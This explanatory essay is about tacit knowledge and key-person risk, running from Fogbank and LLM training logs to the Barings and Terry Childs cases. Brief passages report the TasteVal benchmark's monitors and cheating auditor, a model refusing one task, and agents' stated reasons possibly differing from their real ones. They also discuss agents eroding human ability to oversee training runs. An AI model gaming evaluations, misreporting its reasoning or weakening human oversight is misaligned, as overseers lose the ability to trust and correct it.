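The journals contained very good instructions, but Collins recalls in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021) that nobody got the laser working without having spent time in a laboratory that already had a working one. The usual problem was the wire between a large capacitor (a device that stores electric charge) and the laser's top electrode. Anyone working from a circuit diagram naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the wire too long. The long wire had too much inductance, a resistance to sudden changes in current, to deliver the very sudden pulse the laser needs. Visitors to a working laboratory had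 seen a complicated metal frame holding the capacitor up next to the electrode, so they built a frame too.

A visitor could copy the frame without knowing what it was for. In this way, a working example passes on knowledge that its owner hasn't put into words, and in principle even knowledge that nobody has. The Fogbank engineers had no working example to visit because the only factory had closed.

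Collins argued that some tacit rules may be impossible to state even in principle. In his example, people who can solve equations know that *x* means the same in chalk as in ink, and when a capital X means something different, but any list of such rules would grow without end and never tell a beginner how to handle a new case. If he is right, a firm cannot turn all of its know-how into documents. His laser study does not establish that much, because the length of the wire is easy to write down once somebody has noticed that it matters.

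Collins later found a slower case. In the late 1970s Russian physicists measured the quality factor of sapphire, which describes how long a piece of it keeps vibrating. Western laboratories did not repeat the measurement until the summer of 1999. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) attributes at least some of the delay to a failure to pass on tacit knowledge. Twenty years is a long time to take to reproduce one measurement, though the two groups may have had little contact and no deadline for much of it.

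### Could nuclear weapons be uninvented?

In 1995 the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi applied this idea to nuclear weapons as a whole. They argued that building a bomb takes skill as well as knowledge of the physics, and that people learn this skill by practice and from other practitioners. If design, testing and manufacture all stopped, the skill would fade as its holders retired and died. Anyone who later wanted a bomb would have to reinvent much of it, and to that extent nuclear weapons would have been uninvented. This was their reply to the common claim that the world can never get rid of nuclear weapons because nobody can forget how they work.

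They summed up their argument in The Independent, using the first atomic bombs as an example. The physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos because he thought designing a bomb would be too easy once there was enough plutonium or uranium. Los Alamos eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them to work on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

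One objection is that other people have worked out how to build a bomb. Several countries did so after the United States, without being taught by the Americans in any ordinary sense. In the 1960s the Livermore laboratory in California tested whether newcomers could design one. It picked three young physicists because they knew nothing about nuclear weapons, gave them only unclassified material and asked for a credible design. They produced one, as the title of Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* indicates.

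This weakens the argument less than it seems to. The three physicists designed a bomb on paper but never had to machine a part, which is the stage at which Collins's laser builders failed. The countries that followed the United States also had some help, such as from British scientists who had worked at Los Alamos and Soviet spies there. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* is about where later nuclear states found their skilled people, a question that matters only if documents are not enough. The reply does show that later builders have the great advantage of knowing it can be done.

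A better objection is that the United States recovered Fogbank. It stopped making the material for about 15 years and lost nearly all the people who had made it, then relearned the process in about two years once it had a factory. The new process is better understood than the old one, and NNSA says the product is as good as the original or better. *Curating the Stockpile*, published by the pro-disarmament group Nuclear Watch New Mexico, concludes that the recovery took nothing more than some emphasis on the problem. Others had used Fogbank to argue that old warheads could not be maintained and that the country needed new ones.

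The recovery took more than emphasis. It needed a new factory, the whole system of weapons laboratories, some surviving records and a customer who would wait. But it suggests that a 15-year lapse in practice leaves a gap of only a few years, a modest kind of uninvention, at least in a rich country that wants to close the gap. That delay would be tolerable for a navy with old warheads still in service, but far too long for a company whose rivals release better models every few months.

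### Keeping know-how alive

Weapons laboratories have tried several ways to avoid another Fogbank, and the evidence for them is uneven. The cheapest is to save documents and record interviews with people before they retire. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) devoted an issue of its magazine to the subject, covering its research centre for preserving knowledge and changes in how it teaches weapons staff. The issue also describes the teams that classify and guard that knowledge, whose work limits the number of people who can learn it. Interviews can capture what people know and can explain, and a good interviewer will draw out more than a retiring engineer would think to write, but they would not have captured the impurity. Collins's study is another reason for caution, because scientists who had read clear instructions still built lasers that did not work.

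Apprenticeship, or simply time spent beside someone doing the work, has the best evidence. In the laser study, it distinguished the laboratories that succeeded from those that failed, and success was easy to judge. The sample was small, though, and the laboratories that arranged visits may also have been more determined. Apprenticeship also requires that someone still be doing the work when the apprentice arrives.

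Keeping a process running meets that requirement, and it would probably have preserved Fogbank, including the impurity that nobody knew about. But it is expensive. The delay cost $69 million, or $4.6 million a year over 15 years, and a factory using an explosive solvent would very likely have cost more than that to run. Pantex alone spent $24 million in one year on stand-by. By that comparison, letting Fogbank lapse was defensible, and the mistake was to start relearning it too late. Keeping a process running is worth the money when delay is very expensive, as it was for the hypothetical AI lab that lost $100 million for every month without its researcher.

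A cheaper option is to practise on a small scale, or to rebuild something before anyone needs it. In its review of the earlier warhead, NNSA had recommended demonstrating processes "early and often". Work at the pilot plant revealed which techniques affected quality, but the plant did not run long enough to show whether small batches would have exposed the impurity.

Managers tend to put off paying for any of these methods because budgets rarely account for forgetting. Lee (2024) notes in *Tolerated Organizational Forgetting in the U.S. Air Force* that workers may spend up to a quarter of the day looking for information in organisations that have lost knowledge. By 2020 NNSA was again in a similar position. A GAO official told Congress that future warheads would need explosives that NNSA had not made at scale since 1993, and reminded members of what had happened with Fogbank.

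## Training a large language model: what is written down and what leaves with people

A frontier AI lab keeps far better records than the Fogbank plant did, including the training code, the settings of every run and saved copies of each model at many stages. A successor could still lack the judgement of the people who made those runs work, and outsiders can rarely tell how much that judgement matters. Some of the best evidence comes from OpenAI, where several of the people who had built GPT-3 left in 2020 and 2021 and founded Anthropic. This was close to a natural experiment because it separated those people from the code, data and computers, which stayed at OpenAI.

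### After GPT-3's makers left OpenAI

OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020. It had 175 billion *parameters* (weights) and was the most capable language model of its day. Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, left that December, and 14 other researchers eventually joined him at Anthropic, according to *Anthropic*, a profile of the company by Guo, Ao and colleagues.

The GPT-3 paper credits Dario Amodei with designing and leading the research, and names seven people who built the large models and the infrastructure for training them. Amodei and two others of the seven, Tom Brown and Benjamin Mann, went to Anthropic. So did Jared Kaplan, who had led OpenAI's 2020 work on *scaling laws*, according to Contrary Research. These formulas predict how much a model improves as developers make it bigger and train it on more data. Others who went to Anthropic had not trained models, including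 Daniela Amodei, who had run safety and policy, and Jack Clark, who had been policy director.

Anthropic started without any of OpenAI's code. By December 2021 it had published experiments on a model with 52 billion parameters, and Guo and colleagues date the first closed tests of its Claude model to April 2022, 16 months after Amodei left OpenAI. Claude became publicly available in March 2023. Nobody outside Anthropic can say exactly when it matched GPT-3, but one to two years after Amodei left is a reasonable guess.

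OpenAI meanwhile released Codex, a model that writes code, in 2021 and ChatGPT in November 2022. It released GPT-4 in the same month as Claude, and says it finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, 20 months after Amodei left. So the people who left knew enough to build a comparable model elsewhere, and OpenAI's remaining staff and records were enough to build a much better one.

The group had been unhappy with OpenAI's direction since Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019. As far as outsiders can tell, they didn't have enough leverage to change it before they left, even though one of them led the company's most important project.

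The comparison has several weaknesses. Nobody knows how fast OpenAI would have moved if the people who left had stayed, and more than two years passed between GPT-3 and the end of GPT-4's training. Those who left also chose each other. Amodei said "we really trusted each other and wanted to work together", and a team that moves together keeps shared habits that 15 people scattered across 15 employers would lose.

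The largest problem with crediting Anthropic's progress to its particular staff is that GPT-3's training method was partly public. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes how Meta trained a model of the same size by following the settings in the GPT-3 paper, and none of Meta's 19 authors had worked on that paper as an author. It also lists other groups then building large models, including EleutherAI, which had reached 20 billion parameters. Anthropic might therefore have caught up even if it had employed other capable people, perhaps somewhat later.

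### How few people could retrain GPT-4

In April 2025 OpenAI released a recorded conversation between its chief executive, Sam Altman, and three people who had built GPT-4.5. Altman asked how small a team could retrain GPT-4 from scratch with what the company now knew. Alex Paino, who had led the machine-learning side of GPT-4.5's pretraining, guessed five to ten people. GPT-4.5 had taken several teams about two years, with trial runs to find problems early, according to *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, Deciphr's notes on the conversation.

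Paino's figure of five to ten was an estimate of the size of one team, working inside OpenAI with its code, data and machines on a problem that the company had already solved. It doesn't conflict with the technologist's remark in the Brookings commentary that "maybe 100 people" in the world could make a state-of-the-art model, because the technologist was counting everybody who had the skill. Daniel Selsam, who was also in the conversation with Paino, added that just knowing something is possible makes it much easier to do, which was also an advantage for the countries that built nuclear weapons after the United States.

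Extending the frontier is harder than repeating earlier work because some old solutions stop working. In *GPT 4.5*, Lockwood quotes Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, on why the company could not train GPT-4.5 with quite the same software as GPT-4. No single cluster of computers had enough chips, so the team had to spread one training run over several. The Brookings commentary makes the same distinction and maintains that most of the value lies in extending the frontier, which very few people can do.

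Neither number is a bus factor. Paino's estimate fits a lab where 60 people could each do any of the ten jobs in a retraining run, and it also fits a lab where only one person could do a particular job.

The leverage researchers gain from knowing how to train a model seems to wear off. GPT-4 was the best model in the world in 2023, and the people who trained it could presumably have asked for a great deal. Two years later, OpenAI thought a handful of staff could repeat the work. A researcher who knows how last year's model was trained is probably much easier to replace than one who has just solved a problem in the next one.

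### What Meta's engineers wrote down

Meta's OPT-175B is a good test of how much a team can reproduce from written instructions. The GPT-3 paper gave Meta's team the model's size, most of the settings and the knowledge that it would work. On 16 standard tests, OPT-175B roughly matched GPT-3 in ten and did worse in three, and both models gave erratic results in the other three. The training run ended in January 2022, about 20 months after OpenAI published GPT-3.

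Having the recipe did not make the work easy. Susan Zhang, who led the project, described it at a workshop in December 2022, and *Has It Trained Yet?* (Teague, 2022) contains unofficial notes on her talk. Five engineers had about 1,000 chips for three months and expected to need 33 days of continuous training. They spent the first month on about ten false starts, one of them caused by a bug in the code that splits the model's calculations across chips. The worst problems came with scale and were often hard to reproduce in smaller models, so the team could not practise on those first.

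Training ran from 5 November 2021 to 6 January 2022. Lockwood estimates in *OPT-175B* that the run made progress for only 52% to 59% of that time. Hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts, and the engineers replaced more than 100 machines.

The Meta team that trained OPT-175B kept a 114-page logbook, which the company released along with the code. *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* explains that Meta wanted other researchers to be able to build on the work. Much of the logbook is routine, such as notes that a machine is down or that idle chips cost $2,500 an hour, but an outsider can learn a good deal from it and from the paper's summary of it.

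The most useful example concerns *loss*, the model's average error in predicting the next token. Loss should fall steadily during training, but OPT's sometimes shot up and stayed there. The engineers found that they could recover by going back to an earlier saved copy of the model and lowering the *learning rate*, which sets how far each step of training moves the weights. They still had to decide which copy to go back to. They noticed that two other numbers went wrong at about the same time as the loss:

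- The *loss scale*, a multiplier that stops very small numbers from being rounded to zero, collapsed to zero.
- The *activations*, the values that the model's last layer calculates, grew sharply.

So they chose copies where the loss scale was still at least 1 and after which the activations would shrink. Somebody had to watch many failures to learn that, but Zhang and colleagues explained it in a few sentences, and any engineer can now apply the rule without having seen a failure. This is evidence that people can write down at least some of the skill of reading a training log, described in section 1 as know-how that comes from experience.

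Other parts of the logbook show the limits of the written record. Resetting the loss scale rescued the run after some failures but not others, and the paper does not explain why. According to Teague's notes, the team had no formal process for its experiments and made most decisions by debating them. *Infrastructure and platforms for training*, a set of university course notes, uses the logbook as a teaching example and points out that the team recorded the intent of each experiment as well as the results, since curves alone do not show why an engineer changed a setting or stopped a run early. Even so, the logbook includes much less about the arguments that lost than about those that won.

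Few developers have published their training logs. ML Engineering's *Resources* (2024) lists six public logs from 2021 to 2023, published by Meta, Bloomberg, the model library Hugging Face, a Chinese university group and the BigScience collaboration. None is from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic.

### A failure that outsiders watched

Stanford researchers run Marin as an "open lab", publishing their code, data, experiments, settings and training logs (Kilaru and Hall, 2025, *Stanford's Marin foundation model*). In 2025, the loss began to spike while they were training a model with 32 billion parameters.

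For about 70,000 steps the training went more or less as expected, except that there were many more spikes than in the team's earlier 8-billion-parameter model. The training curves were public, so outside experts could look at them and give advice. According to the Marin team's retrospective, some said the run was doomed, some hedged and some thought the spikes looked acceptable. The log was not enough to settle the matter, even for people with relevant experience.

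The Marin team carried on because the loss recovered quickly after each spike and the model was far ahead of their smaller models for the same amount of computation. They acknowledged in their working log that the comparison with the smaller models was loose, since the new run used different data and processed much more of it in each step.

Then the spikes became persistent. The researchers limited the size of each update, skipped steps with unusual values, rebuilt the internal state of the *optimizer* (the algorithm that turns errors into changes to the weights) and tried a different optimizer. Google's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) reports that "nothing helped". Finally, in the middle of training, they added a step to the model's architecture that keeps certain values from growing too large in the attention layers, where the model works out which earlier words matter for the next one, and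 the spikes stopped.

A reader of these records learns the symptoms, an early warning sign (a spike in the size of the updates always came before a spike in the loss), which remedies failed and which one worked. This knowledge could save another team weeks.

The records help much less with the decisions. After 70,000 steps, stopping would have thrown away much expensive computing time, and continuing risked wasting more. The team's rule that quick recovery is a good sign seemed sensible, and people they asked supported it, but it proved unreliable. Nobody could have known from the log when to abandon it. It is also unclear whether someone with more experience would have gone straight to the architecture, or whether the team needed the failed fixes to rule out explanations that were easier to test. An experienced engineer might answer both questions confidently and still be wrong.

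Other teams have handled similar spikes differently. At the 2022 workshop, Aakanksha Chowdhery described what her team at Google had done with PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters.

| Model | What the team linked the spikes to | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM (Google) | Particular batches of training data | Went back to before the batch and skipped it |
| OPT-175B (Meta) | A collapsing loss scale and growing activations | Went back to a healthy copy and lowered the learning rate |
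| Marin 32B (Stanford) | Update spikes first, then the architecture | Tried several fixes, then changed the architecture |

All three remedies worked, but a newcomer who had read the accounts would still have to decide which remedy fitted their problem. Meta's and Google's lessons were public before Marin began and gave the Marin team good ideas to try, but none of those ideas solved its problem.

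Some developers now design their models to avoid spikes. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 400 billion parameters that trained on 17 trillion tokens without a spike. The model includes several features that keep its internal values in range. Another lab can copy those features without knowing how to diagnose a spike, much as the visitors in Collins's laser study copied a metal frame without knowing what it was for. The copied features may no longer be enough when the lab builds a larger model.

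### Playbooks and courses

Most technical reports describe a recipe that worked and say little about what the developers tried first. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) criticizes such reports for "rosy retrospection" and describes the messy parts, including late-night debugging and a subtle bug in the code that splits a model across chips. Lewis Tunstall, who worked on the playbook, maintains in the abstract of his lecture *The Secrets to Training World-Class LLMs* that most of the decisions that really mattered never reach the final paper. He is a practitioner with a book and a lecture to promote, and nobody has counted such decisions, but the Meta and Marin records are consistent with his view.

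Marin has gone furthest in recording small decisions. Its *Selected Experiment Reports* lists dozens of experiments, each with links to the discussion and a short conclusion. The conclusion about z-loss, a small extra penalty used in training, is "z-loss seems not harmful. We'll use it." Another is that a high learning rate is important. Experienced researchers already hold beliefs like these and new ones have to acquire them, but the written conclusions take only a minute to read. Only another experiment can show whether they still hold for a model ten times larger.

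The project has also begun to write down its predictions before a training run starts. In May 2026, Liang (2026), in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, reported that the team had predicted a loss of 2.252 for a model with 129 billion parameters before launching the run, which then achieved a lower loss. If a team can calculate the result beforehand, that part of the skill is in a formula that remains when people leave. But the forecast covers only the final loss and does not help the team decide what to do if something goes wrong during the run.

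Teachers have turned other parts of the skill into ordinary training for engineers. In *Pretraining LLMs*, Foreman (2026) taught a 90-minute session at Argonne, an American national laboratory, for people who know supercomputers but may be new to language models. An hour of it covered how to keep a training run going, including saving copies of the model and restarting automatically after a failure. Less than five years earlier, Meta's engineers had done at least 35 such restarts by hand.

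Post-training has probably become easier to repeat too. According to *From Base to Reasoning Model*, published by the AI company Pluralis, one of its researchers reproduced the main stages within weeks, using an open recipe and a single multi-chip computer. This is only weak evidence about whether one person could match the best post-training at a frontier lab, where the example answers and reward signals are mostly private.

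Public knowledge about training seems to be good enough for a competent team to repeat what the leaders did a year or two ago. If so, a lab that loses a researcher can replace them faster by hiring someone who already knows the basics. But it cannot hire anyone with experience of its own next model, because nobody outside the lab has any.

### Can AI replace a researcher's judgement?

An AI system that could choose experiments as well as a senior researcher would make that researcher much easier to replace. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests how close current models are. It defines *research taste* as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results, and measures the last two.

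The test uses eight new tasks, such as choosing training data or making a model resist adversarial prompts, which are kept private so that no model could have seen them. The model under test describes an experiment in words, a second model (always Claude Opus 4.8) writes and runs the code, and the first model reads the results and decides what to try next. This separates judgement about experiments from programming skill. A run ends after 40 hours of computing on one H100, a powerful AI chip, or after 120 hours in total.

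Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and NVIDIA. The experts were paid to spend 4 to 16 hours reading up on the field. At least two then attempted each task, with the same AI programmer and the same limits. They were not allowed to use AI to design or interpret experiments. The best attempt on each task became the standard for comparison.

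The main measure is the *compute multiplier*. It compares the computing time that the expert and the model need to reach the same score:

compute multiplier = expert's hours ÷ model's hours

If the best expert took 40 hours to reach their final score and the model reached it in 20, the multiplier is 40 ÷ 20 = 2. If the model's final score is lower than the expert's, the comparison uses the model's score, so a model that took 40 hours to reach what the expert reached in 10 gets 10 ÷ 40 = 0.25. Jaffe and Sherburn combine tasks with a geometric mean, so multipliers of 4 on one task and 1 on another give 2. Beating the experts by a wide margin would not raise a model's multiplier in a direct comparison, so they compared the newest models with an earlier one, Claude Opus 5.0, and converted the result to human terms.

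The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3 and cost $282 per run on average. An expert's run cost $9,123, mostly in salary. Multipliers have doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

The figure of 2.3 is rough because there were so few tasks. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so Opus 5.5 may be only slightly better than the best expert attempts. Other limits matter more for a lab that wants to know whether it can do without someone.

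Training OPT-175B took 992 chips about 33 days, or nearly 790,000 chip-hours, while TasteVal allows only 40 chip-hours. A researcher can try many ideas on a small task and learn from each, but she has perhaps one chance at a full pretraining run, where the difficulty is often a problem that small experiments did not reveal.

Every task gives the model a fast and reliable measure of progress, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the measure on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop was not statistically significant, and the comparison is unfair to the model because the experts could see the measure. Opus 5.5 was not part of that test, but if it also lost half its advantage, it would be about level with the experts.

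The best experts first measured how much results varied when they repeated the same experiment, then ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1, a leading model, rarely repeated an experiment. Marin's researchers faced a related problem when they had to decide which spikes mattered.

The TasteVal benchmark provides the question, so it does not cover the judgement a research lead uses to choose one, such as deciding that a lab should work on data quality this year rather than architecture.

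Jaffe and Sherburn used an AI model to classify 540 of the models' final submissions by originality, and found none that contained a new component. They found none among the experts' submissions either, most of which combined known methods, while 8% changed one substantially. So TasteVal gives no reason to think the experts were more original in these conditions, and 40 hours with one chip may be too little for anyone to invent much.

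However, the model is cheap enough that a lab could run it 30 times for the price of one expert attempt, or let it think for longer. Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 write at least 200,000 tokens between experiments, unless the running experiment finished first, and its multiplier rose by a factor of 1.38, although that might be chance.

Judgement about what is worth doing is harder to test, because experts disagree about it. Anthropic researchers built TASTE (2026), a benchmark of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. A model's score is how often it prefers the same proposal as experienced researchers. The Anthropic researchers estimate that a human researcher would agree with those preferences 77% of the time. The preferences may also be wrong, since the benchmark does not compare them with the results of carrying out the proposals.

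The TasteVal results probably mean that AI greatly shortens the time a lab needs to replace some researchers and barely changes it for others. Someone who tunes a well-defined part of post-training may already be fairly easy to replace. Someone who can tell in week three that a run is failing, or who chooses what the lab works on, keeps most of her leverage. Her leverage may even grow for a while, because knowing which experiments to run becomes more valuable as experiments get cheaper. This advantage may not last long if AI keeps improving at the current rate, but Jaffe and Sherburn warn that AI may improve more slowly at other parts of research taste than at the part they measured.

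A lab that relies on a model also becomes dependent on which tasks the model will do. Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight tasks, so Jaffe and Sherburn had to score it on the other seven. A company that rents a model from a rival is also subject to the rival's rules about what the model may help with, and the rival can change those rules.

### Fewer people who understand the work

In TasteVal, one AI model designs the experiments and another writes the code. Two more check the messages between them, and an auditor model looks for cheating afterwards. Humans confirm any cheating the auditor reports. Jaffe and Sherburn had good scientific reasons for this arrangement, and they read some of the transcripts. A lab might adopt something similar because it is cheap, and then no employee would follow the work from start to finish.

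The immediate effect might be small, since senior staff would still remember how to do the work. But Meta's engineers learned to choose good restart points by living through failures, and an engineer who only reads an agent's report that it has restarted the run does not get that practice. As with Fogbank, the organisation may not notice the loss until it needs the skill again, for example when a larger model fails in a way the agents have not seen. No study has yet measured whether this is happening at AI labs, but it is plausible, because people in an experiment by Oertel and colleagues found fewer errors in code they had made with AI than in code they had written themselves.

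AI agents also have an advantage over people here because they write almost everything down. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 think for longer, it often wrote down a numerical prediction before an experiment and the conditions under which it would stop. Meta's team settled such questions by talking, and most of what they said is lost. However, the reasons an agent writes down may not be its real ones.

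Losing experts makes the remaining ones harder to overrule, which puts control at risk. Suppose a team has eight people who can judge whether a training run is healthy. Agents take over the monitoring, five of the eight move to other work or leave, and nobody trains successors because the agents are doing well. The lab now needs fewer people for daily work, but only three can tell when the agents are wrong. If one of them insists on sole control of the monitoring system, at most two others are competent to carry out a second-person review, and both may be her close colleagues.

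A lab can prevent some of this by keeping people in practice. It could ask engineers to diagnose a failing run before they see the agent's diagnosis, and then compare the two. That would slow some urgent decisions, but it would show the lab how many of its staff can still diagnose a run without the agent.

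## Barings Bank and San Francisco's network: one person with unchecked access

If one of the few people who can still judge a training run insists on sole control of the monitoring system, her lab has to decide whether to overrule her. Managers at the British bank Barings and in San Francisco's city government once faced much the same choice. Barings could have taken away Nick Leeson's extra powers with a memo but never did, and he lost more money than the bank had. San Francisco ordered its principal network engineer, Terry Childs, to hand over control of the city's network, but could not enforce the order for 12 days.

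### A trader who kept his own books

In 1992 Leeson became general manager and head trader of Barings Futures Singapore, a small subsidiary of a London merchant bank more than 230 years old. He also ran its *back office*, the staff who record trades, confirm them with the other side and make the payments. Banks normally keep these staff apart from the traders, so that someone independent will notice if a trader misreports his business. According to Euromoney's *Why Barings was doomed*, Leeson had set up the back office himself, installing its system and recruiting its staff.

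Leeson's authorised business carried little risk. Futures contracts on the Nikkei index of Japanese shares traded in both Singapore and Osaka, at slightly different prices. His job was to buy in the cheaper market, sell the same amount in the more expensive one, and collect the difference when the prices came together. If the index fell, he would lose in one market what he gained in the other. Instead he bought in both, betting that the index would rise, and sold options without permission. He hid the results in an account numbered 88888. *Not Just One Man*, a chapter on the collapse that draws on the official inquiry, explains that he had asked a systems consultant to leave this account out of the daily reports to London.

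He created his apparent profits by changing recorded prices. On 20 January 1995, for example, he traded 6,984 contracts between the secret account and an official one at an index level of 18,950. His staff then recorded the trades at an average of 19,019. Each contract was worth ¥500 per index point, so the 69-point change moved about ¥240 million of profit into the official account and left the same loss in the secret one. An independent settlement clerk comparing the records with the exchange's prices would have seen the discrepancy that day.

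| Period | Profit Leeson reported | Actual result |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | £8.8 million | £21 million loss |
| 1994 | £28.5 million | £185 million loss |
| 1995, until the collapse | £18.6 million | £619 million loss |

Barings planned to pay him a bonus of US$720,000 for 1994.

### What the auditors asked for

Some people at Barings saw the danger early. In March 1992 James Bax, who ran the bank's business in the region, warned in a memo that it was "in danger of setting up a structure which subsequently proves disastrous" (Los Angeles Times, *Barings Brass Apparently Knew of Risky Investments*, 1995).

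Barings' internal auditors examined the Singapore office in the summer of 1994. They called Leeson's position "an excessive concentration of powers" and warned that he could override the controls. They recommended that he stop supervising the back office, signing cheques, and approving the regular checks of Barings' records against the exchange's figures and against the bank statements.

The same auditors also wrote that losing Leeson to a competitor "would speed erosion of Barings Futures Singapore's profitability", and that the bank should keep him as long as possible, according to The Independent's *Dutch clinch Barings deal*. They accepted that he would have to stay active in both offices for the time being, because the back office had no experienced senior staff. The 24-page audit therefore gave the managers who read it both a warning about Leeson and a reason to leave him alone.

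Simon Jones, the regional operations manager, told the auditors that Leeson would give up the four duties "with immediate effect", but Leeson kept all of them. Jones later testified that the chief executive had told him to concentrate on problems in New York, according to The Independent's *I should have stopped Leeson, admits Barings director*. Jones regretted the delay and admitted that he had "prioritised wrongly". He also said that the final audit reached his office on 1 November in a confidential envelope addressed to a colleague who was away. The judge asked why he had not simply sent the report to Leeson and told him to get on with it.

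Other managers also failed to check Leeson. The auditors had wanted an experienced person to run the back office, but senior management answered that there was not enough work for a full-time treasury and risk manager. London then suggested sending one of its own executives, who declined to move (Gleeson and Eisenhammer, 1995, *Errors that let Leeson ruin bank*). In October the group treasurer arranged to question Leeson in Singapore, but Leeson arranged at the last minute to be in London. In July 1995 Kenneth Clarke, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, summarised the Board of Banking Supervision's *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995) for Parliament, saying that nobody at Barings had accepted responsibility for Leeson's activities throughout 1994 (Hansard, 1995).

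Bax did not agree to split Leeson's job until early February 1995, and Leeson fled on 23 February. By 27 February the losses had reached £827 million, or £927 million including the cost of closing his positions, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995). Barings had about £350 million of capital. According to the same article, the £208 million Leeson had lost by the end of 1994 might not have destroyed the bank. Three-quarters of the losses came at least two months after the final audit reached Singapore. The Dutch bank ING bought Barings for £1 and put £660 million into it.

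It is less clear whether Leeson had leverage over his managers. The Independent's reporters concluded in March 1995 that Barings had ignored the warnings because it did not want to upset a profitable business. Jones blamed overwork, and a High Court judge later found a "very high level of fault" in the local management (The Independent). Government inspectors in Singapore went further and accused the chief executive and Bax of playing down a £50 million hole in the accounts in early 1995, which both men denied. None of these accounts describes Leeson threatening to resign. The audit does show that the people whose job was to restrain him feared losing him, which probably made a routine recommendation easier to put off. But the case is only weak evidence that key people bargain with their employers, because nobody at Barings pushed Leeson hard enough to show whether he would.

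### The managers' sum

Barings could have estimated the cost of restricting Leeson as *p* × *T* × *V*, using his reported profit as *V*, which was about £2.4 million a month in 1994. If his managers thought there was a 0.5 chance that he would leave over losing the back office (*p*), and that finding another trader as good would take 12 months (*T*), the expected cost would have been 0.5 × 12 × £2.4 million = £14.4 million. They saw almost no benefit to weigh against this cost, because they believed that his positions cancelled out.

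They had left out the harm that someone in Leeson's position could do. If he could lose £827 million, the restriction was worth £14.4 million if it cut the chance of such a loss by at least 1.7 percentage points. Barings' owners could lose only their £350 million of capital, so for them the restriction had to cut the chance by about 4 points to be worth that much. Others bore the rest of the loss, including investors who held £100 million of the parent company's bonds and lost most of it.

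This calculation uses a loss that nobody knew in advance. But the managers could have asked how much a dishonest person could lose in Leeson's job without guessing how likely he was to be dishonest. The answer was everything the bank had, because Barings assumed that his positions would always match and so set no overall limit on their size. The managers in London admired Leeson, so they would have had to ask the question about the job rather than about him.

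The figure for *V* was also wrong, and it had come from Leeson. In 1994 he was in fact losing £15.4 million a month. With the true value, the cost of the restriction is 0.5 × 12 × (−£15.4 million), or minus £92.4 million, so Barings would have gained from his departure. A manager who relies on a key person's own reports to estimate that person's value may not find such a mistake until somebody else checks the records, which the proposed restriction would have required. Automatic tests that score the models reduce this risk at AI labs, but it is greater where the same researcher builds the model and chooses the tests.

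The estimate of *p* was also doubtful. The auditors wanted someone else to sign the cheques and check the bank statements, but they did not propose to cut Leeson's pay or stop him trading. Most traders would be glad to lose such chores. If he had threatened to resign over this change, that would have been a good reason to look at the accounts. *T* was also smaller than it seemed, because Barings needed an experienced settlements manager rather than a second Leeson.

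After Barings collapsed, its new owner, ING, promised about £95 million in bonuses to keep the remaining staff. ING regarded the payments as essential, even though Barings' bondholders were losing their money. The ordinary staff, as a group, could get this money because they were hard to replace then.

### How one engineer came to hold every password

The facts of the San Francisco case come from *People v. Childs* (2013), in which the California Court of Appeal upheld Childs's conviction. Childs joined the city's telecommunications department in 2003. From 2005 he built FiberWAN, a fibre-optic network to carry email, databases and internet access for most city departments. He had lobbied to build it himself instead of leaving the work to Cisco, which made the equipment.

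At first Childs and another engineer, Glacier Ybanez, both used the administrator password, and all the network engineers could read the configurations, the instructions that make each device work. Then Ybanez spent many months on another assignment while Childs worked on FiberWAN alone. When Ybanez came back in the spring of 2007, the passwords were different and the backup configurations were gone from the shared server. Childs refused to give him the new passwords because he feared Ybanez would reveal them to management if pressed. Ybanez said he would, since the passwords did not belong to him.

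The department moved the only other person who had access and did not replace him. Moving people between projects normally spreads knowledge, but this move concentrated it in one person.

Their manager, Herbert Tong, found out that May, when a department had trouble reaching a state database while Childs was away without his phone or laptop. Ybanez had to explain that he could not get into the network, and Tong understood that the city now depended on one man. He decided not to confront Childs, who was hard-working and volatile, because he feared Childs would do less work in response. Tong was under pressure to finish the network, which he thought would take another six to nine months, and he could then move Childs to something else. He believed engineers could get in through the devices' password-recovery feature if necessary.

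After a power cut in December 2007, Childs proposed disabling password recovery on a device in one department to protect it against intruders. Tong agreed, and Childs soon disabled it on the devices in every department. He could not disable it on the core routers, so he erased their stored configurations and left the only working copy in memory that would be wiped if they lost power. Restarting a router to reset its password would then have erased its configuration. In March 2008 he installed modems that let him connect from outside without leaving a record.

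Tong had changed his mind by February 2008. He told Childs to give Ybanez access, and Childs refused. Tong then told Childs to give him the passwords, and Childs refused again, saying that nobody else could run the network and that he had copyrighted the configurations. When the department warned of layoffs that May, Childs told a colleague, "I have the keys to the kingdom", though he later called this a joke about his skill.

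After an incident in June, the department's chief operating officer, Richard Robinson, learned that Childs was the only administrator. A new security manager had come to inventory the equipment, and Childs ranted at her and photographed her until she locked herself in an office. Robinson had the authority to settle the matter but had gone more than a year without knowing about it.

### Twelve days without the controls

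On 9 July 2008 Robinson told Childs that he was moving him to other work and asked for the passwords. City and Cisco staff listened on a speakerphone, ready to test them. Childs first said that he no longer had access, then gave passwords that did not work, and told Robinson that management was not qualified to have the passwords. He had a backup of the configurations in his backpack. A police inspector warned him that he might be breaking the law, but he still did not give working passwords, and the city suspended him.

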